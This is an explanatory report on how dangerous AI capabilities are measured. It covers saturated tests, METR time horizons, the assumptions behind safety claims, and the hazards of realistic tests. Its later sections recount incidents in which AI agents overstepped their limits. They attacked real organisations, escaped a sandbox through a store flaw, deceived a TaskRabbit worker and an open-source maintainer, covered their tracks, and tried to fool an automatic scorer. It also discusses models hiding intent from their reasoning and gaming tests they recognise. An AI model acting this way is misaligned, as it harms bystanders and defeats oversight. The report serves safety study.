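Tests can also overstate a model's danger. In AISI's simulated hacking tests, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and in some runs it attacked targets without permission. AISI does not yet know how much the suspicion influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that its surroundings are fake, the test makes it look more dangerous than it is.

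### Tests that have reached their ceiling

A test stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning setting, so a better model cannot score higher. OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training, which would have inflated the score. The company has retired two older hacking tests because they were saturated. For the same reason, it is considering retiring two of the four biology tests it uses for its "High" warning level.

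The best-known example comes from METR, an independent non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less, so METR needed much longer ones as models improved.

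When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and new testing software in January, its horizon estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. The estimates also become very uncertain near the limit of what the tasks can measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which tabulates METR's data as of October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At an 80% success rate, the same model's horizon is about 70 minutes.

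*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 of METR's tasks and 26 models and finds that the time-horizon scale is uneven. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A model therefore moves from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

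METR's major update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

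The open-ended tasks are probably more relevant for evaluating strategy. Models have improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Nobody can check automatically whether an alliance was wise, and it may take months to find out. A long time horizon on software tasks could therefore overstate a model's strategic ability. The poor results on judgement are also only lower bounds, and better elicitation might improve them.

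### Adding proxies together

One way around the weaknesses of single tests is to collect results from many. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* announces a website by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, and the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of threats to human survival. The site gathers published test scores, where any exist, for the nine dangerous capabilities listed by Shevlane and colleagues, and relates these capabilities to four scenarios in which AI systems take control from people.

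Its makers acknowledge several gaps. For many leading tests, nobody has published scores for the latest models, and when they wrote, almost a year had passed since anyone had run RepliBench, which tests skills a model would need to copy itself. Academics have given little serious attention to how a takeover might happen. Nobody knows exactly how capable a system must be in each area before it becomes dangerous, and even if someone did, the available tests might not measure that level reliably.

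A commenter on the announcement asked whether careless developers would train their models to score well on the site. Someone replying on behalf of the site argued that these developers have little commercial reason to do this for tests of bioweapons knowledge, but already do it for commercially useful tests such as METR's. If so, some scores on the site will be inflated while others are out of date.

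The site is useful mainly as a record of what evaluators have and have not measured. The scores cannot show how close a takeover is, because each is at best a lower bound on one ability, and nobody knows how the abilities would work together. The ten-step calculation shows how much the answer depends on how they combine.

### The assumptions behind a reassuring result

A developer who argues that a model is safe because it failed tests for dangerous capabilities relies on assumptions that the tests cannot confirm. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists ten such assumptions. Three concern existing models, and seven concern forecasts, in which evaluators look for *precursors*, abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one.

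| What the evaluator assumes | How far she can justify it, in Barnett and Thiergart's view in 2024 |
|---|---|
| **Existing models** | |
| She has considered every relevant way the system could cause harm | Perhaps for misuse by people; much harder for systems acting on their own |
| A system that fails the proxy would also fail the dangerous task | Potentially for misuse; unclear how for systems acting on their own |
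| She has drawn out the system's ability adequately | Perhaps for misuse, if she has tools that attackers lack; unclear how for systems acting on their own |
| **Future models** | |
| She has considered every relevant threat from the next models | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for systems acting on their own |
| Her proxies measure the precursors well | Same difficulties as for existing models |
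| The dangerous ability cannot appear without the precursors | Not rigorously at present |
| She has drawn out the precursors adequately | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| The gap between precursor and danger is wide enough for her to notice in time | Not reliably |
| She tracks everything that makes models more capable | May be feasible, especially if developers must report honestly |
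| Her forecasts are accurate | No track record yet |

Misuse is the easier case because the evaluator only has to get more out of the model than the people who might misuse it. She can have a version without safety training while they have only the public one, although this advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the model. To judge what a system could do on its own, she would need to get close to the limit of its ability. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to halt development if they cannot.

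Evaluators have since made some progress on elicitation. When METR tested GPT-5, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about reasons the results might be misleading, and the answers increased METR's confidence in the results. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning also suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. But that review depended on the chain of thought revealing the model's intentions, and OpenAI's experiments with Astra a year later showed how easily a newer model can keep its intentions out of its chain of thought.

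Developers also now state more of their reasoning about proxies. In one of its new biology tests, OpenAI asks a model to predict how small changes to a human protein affect its function. OpenAI argues that this task is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly at it probably has limited ability at the dangerous task. Here the company openly states the second assumption in the table. But it also says the warning threshold was difficult to set, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

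The assumptions about precursors remain much harder to defend. A dangerous ability may appear so soon after its precursor that no test falls between them, or at the same time if one improvement produces both. For example, an evaluator might assume that an agent will make steady profits in a simulated company before it can manipulate a real one, but nobody has shown that these abilities must appear in that order.

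### Acting on incomplete evidence

Since tests cannot prove that a model is safe, developers set warning thresholds below the level they consider dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart note that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both discuss such a "safety buffer". Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer takes extra precautions and hopes to have enough time before a model reaches the dangerous level.

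In biology, for example, OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory skill for its "High" level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. On one test, a set of virology questions, Astra scored 56%, while OpenAI estimates that an expert at the 80th percentile scores 31%. With refusals counted as correct answers, Astra passed the thresholds on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treats it as High. The company describes this as a precaution and says that laboratory studies may change the conclusion.

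A developer that makes a "cannot rule out" judgement acts before it has shown that the model has crossed the threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, restricted access to them, and paused work that did not meet the new rules.

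By September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. In Irregular's tests, Astra never successfully attacked a fully protected target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. But OpenAI's own experts had watched it defeat the official release of the browser and a well-protected operating system. Those successes set a lower bound on Astra's capability that the failures did not reduce, because the question was what the model could do.

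Anthropic had promised extra safeguards once its AI sped up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one, and in August it said that it did not believe it had reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, which includes values both below and above Anthropic's threshold.

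Outsiders cannot easily check that estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR did the kind of outside review that Barnett and Thiergart had asked for, but the public has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

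### When the proxy overstates

Caution of this kind has large downsides if the proxy exaggerates the danger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that time horizons from benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He uses internal data from OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier than tasks a computer can grade. He reports that the length of task AI completes with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He used little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail. In biology, too, a controlled trial found that AI helped novices less than the proxies had suggested.

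A developer that restricts a harmless model delays useful work and pays for safeguards it does not need. OpenAI says that monitoring every use of Astra with tool access has a "significant compute cost". Refusals meant to stop attackers can also block honest scientists, although OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors.

These drawbacks can still be worth accepting. Suppose missing a real danger would be 100 times as harmful as restricting a harmless model. Restriction then makes sense whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. But for models close to that cutoff, about 99 in 100 restrictions will prove unnecessary. Outsiders who see only the false alarms may conclude that the developer is exaggerating the risks, and competitors may decide not to restrict their own models.

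A proxy also stops helping a developer tell dangerous models from harmless ones once every new model passes it, because the developer has to say "cannot rule out" each time. The developer can then either restrict all the new models or look for a harder and more realistic test.

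## How can the measurement itself cause harm?

A harder and more realistic test gives a system more room to do damage, and publishing the results can do damage too. Shevlane and colleagues describe four hazards of running and reporting dangerous capability evaluations: they can spread dangerous abilities, push competing developers to take more risks, encourage superficial safety improvements, or hurt people during the test. A test that gives an agent $10,000 and six months to build a business and win allies in a real town carries all four hazards, and some of them are worse for strategy than for other abilities.

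### What others can learn from a test

Evaluators publish results as a warning, but some readers will use them to decide what to attempt. Shevlane and colleagues recall a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. If the evaluator reports that her agent gained control of the town's taxi trade, a criminal group learns, even without knowing how the agent did it, that an agent can do this and that an attempt might be worth the money.

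Anyone who obtains the records of a test can also train a model on them. Records of the town test would include months of real negotiations and show which approaches worked. They would probably be better than simulation data for training a manipulative system, because they show how real people respond.

Elicitation techniques can spread in the same way. The best-documented case is Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal by itself over many steps. According to *Managing risks of our own work* by ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center team that later became METR, Auto-GPT's author said that a description of the team's GPT-4 tests had inspired him. ARC Evals thinks a similar project would probably have appeared soon anyway, partly because the makers of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, had developed the idea independently. The case shows that a description can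 pass on an idea, but not that the tests made much difference.

ARC Evals became cautious about what it published, and removed the complete records of test runs and the more detailed accounts of what the agents did well and badly from its next report on agents. Its best guess was that fuller publication would reduce risk overall, but some reviewers of the draft had serious concerns. It offered to consider requests from safety researchers and planned to share some of the material with AI companies and policymakers. But outsiders can't check a test whose methods they haven't seen. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) suggests that a company or country may have good reason to tell others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, but that methods that draw more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be too sensitive to share.

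Sometimes evaluators train an ability into a model to find out how capable it could become. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish doing this with off-the-shelf methods from doing research original enough for an academic conference, and say the latter may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment. Before the town test, a developer might train a model for weeks on raising money, recruiting helpers and outwitting rivals, so that nobody could blame a poor result on weak elicitation. If the model then did well, it would be hard to tell whether the training had revealed the ability or created it. In either case, the company would have a model more dangerous than the product it meant to sell, and someone could steal a copy.

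*Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, a post on an online forum, uses the term "ascension kit" for a set of capabilities that would let a model disempower humans. The term comes from the computer game NetHack, where it means the equipment a player needs to win. The post asks how anyone could tell that a system was assembling such a kit without building parts of one. It also warns that test code posted online may end up in the training data of later models, some of which may be dangerous.

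### How results change what developers do

When a company reports that its unreleased agent has built a profitable business among real competitors, other companies may read the warning as a product announcement. Shevlane and colleagues worry that rivals would then hurry their own releases and spend less time on safety. Scores for dangerous capabilities tend to rise with general ability, so a rival may learn that it is falling behind and cut its safety work to catch up. This pressure is probably stronger for strategy than for most other dangerous abilities, because customers will pay for a system that can plan, negotiate and raise money, while a high score on a test of bioweapons knowledge has much less commercial value.

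Shevlane and colleagues outline a policy for sharing results between developers that would reduce the pressure. Developers would promptly report unexpected alignment problems, with only a general description of how they trained the model. They would announce a dangerous capability only when a model crossed a set threshold, and would withhold other details until release. The threshold could be high enough that an announcement would reveal little about smaller improvements. Developers would first have to agree on a threshold, which is hard for strategic ability because it has no fixed scale.

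Developers can also improve a model's results without making it safer. Volkswagen did something similar by selling cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution while a test was running. Suppose the agent bribes an official in the town, and the developer trains it until it stops. The agent may have learned not to bribe officials at all, or only not to bribe them in situations that look like the test. This can even happen by accident, if test materials posted online end up in a model's training data.

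Shevlane and colleagues suggest that evaluators keep some tests private. But even if developers never train on the tests, they will tend to drop training methods whose models fail and keep those whose models pass. Over many years, this could select for methods that produce models good at appearing safe.

A realistic test makes false reassurance more persuasive. Regulators may doubt a good score on a quiz about bribery, but six months of honest trading among real people in one town sounds conclusive, even though it shows only how the agent behaved there.

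### Harm while the test is running

In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview about her work leading ARC Evals, Barnes said that someone should check whether potentially dangerous AI systems are safe before they get access to the internet. A direct test of strategy can't follow that order, because the test includes giving the system internet access.

ARC Evals took precautions in its later experiments with agents. A person supervised every run and was told not to continue if the agent was about to deal with someone who had not consented or do anything unethical or illegal. In a task about targeted phishing, which means sending a deceptive message to a chosen person to steal a password or other information, the experimenter simulated the victim's replies. These rules did not apply to the earlier GPT-4 test, in which a TaskRabbit worker dealt with the model without knowing it was an AI.

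For strategy, this kind of care removes much of what the evaluator wants to measure, because an experimenter who plays the victim also decides how gullible the victim is. Real opponents who agree to take part beforehand know that the system is trying to outmanoeuvre them, so they are more suspicious than usual or play along for fun, as many of the journalists did with the vending machine. The test can also affect people who never consented to it. For example, a landlord who agreed to take part might accept an offer from the agent and end the lease of a café whose owner has never heard of the test.

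The effects can also outlast the test. An evaluator can delete a simulated town, but after six months in a real one, the agent may have signed a lease, hired two people and gained several hundred followers. When she switches it off, the rent and wages are still due. A competitor that went out of business during the test will not reopen, and people who came to trust the agent may go on acting on what it told them. The *Singapore Consensus* lists the ability to earn or seize money and computing power among the capabilities that could undermine human control. An agent that did well in the town would already hold some of both, and the evaluator could take back only the assets she knew about.

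She is also one of the agent's obstacles, because her spending limits and her power to stop the run can keep it from reaching its goal. The test measures how well the agent overcomes obstacles. This can cause trouble even if the agent doesn't want to escape. If she tells it to make as much profit as possible but spend no more than $300 on any purchase, it might ask its customers to pay the suppliers directly, which would follow the wording of the limit but defeat its purpose.

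A person supervising a test may not notice when the agent does something harmful. ARC Evals considered whether an agent that understood its situation well enough could disguise harmful actions from the experimenter. Its tests strongly indicated that its own agents could not, and its staff sometimes let routine steps run without approving each one, though they approved every action in a web browser. ARC Evals expected to need more care as models improved, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that it was right.

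Plans that involve many people are especially hard to supervise because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out, a complex course of action often consists of steps that look harmless individually. An agent's e-mails to suppliers might each be polite and lawful but together give it control of a town's only warehouse.

### Why the danger grows with the ability

A simple formula shows how the dangers of a run combine. Let *s* be the chance that the system acts beyond the scope of the test, *c* the chance that containment fails when it does, and *L* the average loss if containment fails. Then:

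expected harm = *s* × *c* × *L*

The formula leaves out harm from published information and harm within the scope of the test, such as distress to customers. The invented figures below are for three agents that take the same test under the same precautions.

| Agent | Acts beyond scope (*s*) | Containment fails (*c*) | Loss (*L*) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1% | 1% | $10,000 | $1 |
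| Middling | 5% | 10% | $1 million | $5,000 |
| Strong | 20% | 50% | $1 billion | $100 million |

As the agent being tested becomes more capable, containment fails more often because the same precautions have to hold against a cleverer agent. The potential loss rises even more steeply, because a weak agent can do little more than waste its budget, while a strong one can use it to acquire far more.

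It is less certain that a more capable agent will go beyond its scope more often. It will see more routes to its goal, including forbidden ones, but it may also understand its instructions better and follow them more faithfully. Even if the strong agent went beyond its scope only once in 1,000 tests, the expected harm would still be $500,000, 100 times that of the middling agent.

The evaluator doesn't know beforehand which agent she has. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that it is weak, a 9% chance that it is middling and a 1% chance that it is strong. The expected harm is then about $1 million, and more than 99.9% of it comes from the possibility that the agent is strong, which is the possibility she is running the test to check. She could avoid nearly all the harm by testing only agents she already knew were weak, but she would learn little.

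The evaluator also has to choose when to stop the test. She needs to let the agent show enough ability to be worth reporting, but stop it before it has enough money and support to make stopping it difficult. A slow agent may take months to get from the first point to the second, but a strong one might pass both in a weekend.

Precautions can lower all three factors. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that a test with maximum realism and no precautions might cause the harm it is meant to detect. They suggest giving agents goals that are very unlikely to lead to serious harm, and placing them in environments where causing harm is difficult and brings them little benefit. For example, an agent might have to capture a harmless "flag" instead of a real asset.

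Precautions that make harm difficult are a plausible safeguard for propensity tests, because an agent can reveal a bad tendency by the way it goes after a harmless target. They interfere more with tests of strategic capability, which have to show how far an agent can get against people who resist, because the same precautions usually also limit how far the agent can get.

### What if the developer will release the system anyway?

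Defenders of direct testing reasonably reply that critics should count only the risk that the test adds. If a developer is about to release a model to millions of people, some of them will give it money, accounts and ambitious goals, and nobody will check its messages before it sends them. A supervised test a few weeks earlier adds little to that risk. Suppose the release carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster and the test a 1-in-100,000 chance. The test then adds 1% to the risk, so it is worth running if its result would prevent more than 1% of the disasters that the release would otherwise cause.

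ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* states a similar principle, that ARC Evals would impose risks on society only when they were small compared with those AI developers impose and in proportion to the benefits. ARC Evals appointed a committee that could advise on its potentially most catastrophic activities and criticise it in public, but could not overrule it. The principle suited the GPT-4 tests because OpenAI was about to release the model, and people at OpenAI and some of its customers had already been using it with less supervision than in the tests.

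Not testing can also cause harm. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst that could happen. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect how eager to please its GPT-4o model had become, and the model affirmed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm, in some users, who had not agreed to take part in a test.

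But the comparison with a release is fair only if the test and the release involve much the same system, and often they don't. Evaluators may test an unreleased model with its safeguards off and extra tools, while customers get one that refuses some requests, through accounts the company can close. In the example, the risk of 1 in 1,000 is for the restrained version, and the risk from testing the unrestrained one might be much higher than 1 in 100,000. The argument is stronger for models whose developers publish the underlying files, because users can then remove the safeguards themselves.

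The defenders' reply also assumes that the model will be released, although the test result may prevent that. If the developer would release the model untested, testing it first probably reduces the overall risk. If the developer would keep the model back without a test, then testing exposes the world to a system it would never have encountered, and all the risk is additional. Because a developer testing its own model controls that choice, unlike an outside evaluator such as ARC Evals, it could excuse almost any test by planning a reckless release.

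Shevlane and colleagues recommend that developers release a model gradually, increasing its exposure to the outside world as they gather evidence that it is safe. A test that gave the model money, accounts and months of freedom from the start could put people in more danger than the early stages of such a release.

Evaluators must run many tests to rule out even a low success rate, and each test adds risk. If each run carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of disaster, 100 runs carry a total risk of about 1 in 1,000, the same as the risk from the release. Other developers and institutes will add to the total by running their own tests, perhaps with weaker containment.

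A standard that limits the risk of tests relative to the risk of releases also becomes looser as releases become more dangerous. Suppose evaluators may add 1% to the risk that developers impose. If that risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the risk they may take in a test rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, even though containment has not improved. ARC Evals' requirement that a test's benefits be in proportion to its risk could rule out such a test, but evaluators would have to judge the result's value before they had it.

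## What happened when capability tests reached real systems and people?

Capability tests have reached people and systems outside the laboratory. In 2023 a research group let GPT-4 deal with a stranger online. In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that AI agents had acted against outsiders during cybersecurity tests.

Agents gained this reach in three ways. Some evaluators gave them access on purpose, some left a connection open without knowing it, and some set limits that the agents got around. Anyone planning a riskier test can withhold access and check for open connections, but has no simple remedy for an unknown flaw in the limits.

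### Access that evaluators gave on purpose

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether early versions of it could make money, set up copies of themselves and make themselves more robust. This was closer to a test of strategic capability than any of the 2026 cases. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know what such a program could do on a rented computer with a small sum of money. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person, installing another language model on a new server, hiding traces of its activity and hiring people online for simple jobs.

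GPT-4's contact with the outside world went through a researcher who operated a web browser for it. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker for help. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4, which ARC had told to reason aloud, wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

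ARC concluded from preliminary experiments that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating by itself. This result may understate the released model's ability, because ARC could not train the model further for the tasks and tested earlier versions than the one OpenAI released. The known harm was that GPT-4 deceived one worker, which ARC saw as it happened.

By 2026, evaluators commonly gave agents open internet access in tests of hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and because a human attacker would have it too. It also switched off cyber classifiers, the filters developers use to block dangerous hacking. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out.

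In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

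The agent also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left public notes offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. But it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that human vigilance prevented it, not a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

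The open connection made this possible, but it does not explain why an agent used it to deceive people. AISI points out that the challenge was hard, and that in some runs a mistake in the instructions misled the agent into thinking it had to go out of bounds to solve it. But agents also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

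The institute had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models. It now admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The same lapse could happen in any long-running test programme. A permission that was reasonable for a weak agent stays in force until somebody reconsiders it, and if tests of weak agents go smoothly, nobody has a reason to reconsider it.

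### A connection that nobody knew was open

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had not intended its models to reach the internet.

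The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic ran the models without the filters and monitoring that protect its public products, although they kept their safety training. The prompts said the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the tests, left the machines online. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the data.

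In one challenge, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company and attacked the real one, taking credentials and accessing a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to go further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

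In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed some records. Those records revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. This brought the total to seven runs. The company then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as severe.

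The same partner, Irregular, built the tests in all four cases. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* also links Irregular to incidents involving OpenAI and Meta. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the problem to the supply chain for evaluations rather than to four separate model failures. That explanation fits Anthropic's cases much better than the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own research environment.

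### Limits that the agents defeated

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that break-in on 21 July. OpenAI had been running the hacking benchmark ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. To estimate the models' maximum ability, it reduced their refusals and switched off its own filters. It kept the agents off the internet but let them install software through an internal store, which fetched packages on their behalf. Beginning on 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in that store to get online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

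The Hugging Face intrusion did more damage than the other cases. OpenAI reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of the server units that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level control of part of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. They also used login details they had found exposed online to store data and relay traffic through outsiders' accounts.

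About 700 agents joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR together with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but agents found that they could leave messages for one another in the software store. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and one agent sent out hundreds of assignments.

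OpenAI at first believed that the agents were trying to get the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents could already produce the correct answers without the hacking, but they expected the scorer to read the records of their work and disqualify them. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting those answers.

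OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. In its own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded a model for probing systems it was not supposed to touch, and that this behaviour had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

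The investigators describe several limits on their work. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and could not question the research model. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. Most of the roughly 1,300 records were extremely long, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies but could not rule them out. Their main findings are probably sound, since they could trace most messages to the agents that wrote them, but their account of motives depends more on which passages the analysis agents selected.

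### How long it took to notice

The organisations' own reports give these dates:

| Incident | First contact with outside systems | When the evaluator found out | Delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8 July | 20 July | 12 days | An alert about activity inside OpenAI, then a comparison of notes with Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April | 24 July | About three months | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
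| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | About seven months | Assembling records for METR |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Three days | An alert about unusual data leaving a test system |

AISI found its incident fastest, although the alert came from general security monitoring, not from anything designed to watch the test. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the discovery. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day its search turned up the first suspicious records, but the earliest incidents were months old by then. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic was initially able to reach had noticed anything.

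OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the software store, and some of the agents reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this at about the time it happened. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. In early July the agents' heavy use brought the store down, and engineers discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They replaced the store and made some repairs. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

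Hugging Face detected the attack independently and made it public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. A supervisor who can stop a run is a weak safeguard if the signs are scattered among several teams and none sees the whole pattern.

The number of known incidents also depends on who has looked. Gregory Allen, a former official at the US Department of Defense's AI centre, said that Anthropic found its hacks because it started looking, and that nobody knows how widespread autonomous AI hacking is (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders. Reuters revealed in September that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, which OpenAI had not disclosed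 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*).

### Why the two rates are not comparable

Anthropic's first search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. AISI's rate is almost 2,000 times as high, but this does not show that its testing was that much more dangerous.

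Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into somebody else's systems, while AISI counted every action beyond the scope of its test, including failed attempts. The most serious attempts AISI counted all failed, so AISI's rate might be close to zero by Anthropic's standard.

Anthropic and AISI also divided by different totals. Anthropic's total includes every run it reviewed because Claude could have got online. Those runs came from many tests, and in many of them the model may never have had a reason to look outside. AISI's total covers one difficult exercise with internet access deliberately left open.

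The overall rate also depends on which models are tested. Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of AISI's 10 problem runs but only 43 of the 122 total runs, a rate of 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol had 1 problem run in 35, or about 3%, and the other five models had none in 44 runs combined. Without Mythos 5, AISI's overall rate would have been about 1%.

The runs were also not independent. Four of Anthropic's six were attempts at the same challenge and hit the same company. In AISI's test, later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left for them. AISI's staff could examine 122 runs closely, while Anthropic relied on an automated search that missed some records, so its figure counts only what the search found.

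Even a low rate adds up over many tests. If break-ins happened independently in 0.004% of runs, the chance of at least one break-in over 10,000 runs would be about one in three.

### Operational failure or misbehaving models?

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a test.) The company had told the models to capture a flag and had wrongly told them they were offline, so they had some reason to treat everything they found as part of the exercise. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that many people in cybersecurity would see the lapse as sloppy. He said security firms routinely test dangerous tools in sandboxes and are expected to make sure the sandboxes work.

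By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It now says the incidents also reflect two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic also says it should not have relied on what Claude had written to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

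The operational explanation is correct but incomplete. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended, but that does not show that the models behaved well. A model told that a test is offline should still stop if it sees evidence that it has reached real systems, just as a demolition worker told that a building is empty should stop if he hears voices inside.

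OpenAI's case is harder to explain as a lapse in operations, because the company had set limits that the agents broke. They had instructions to use only one specified software flaw. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the others' research into cheating and were inclined to help their peers. OpenAI calls this misaligned behaviour in an unusual situation that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents.

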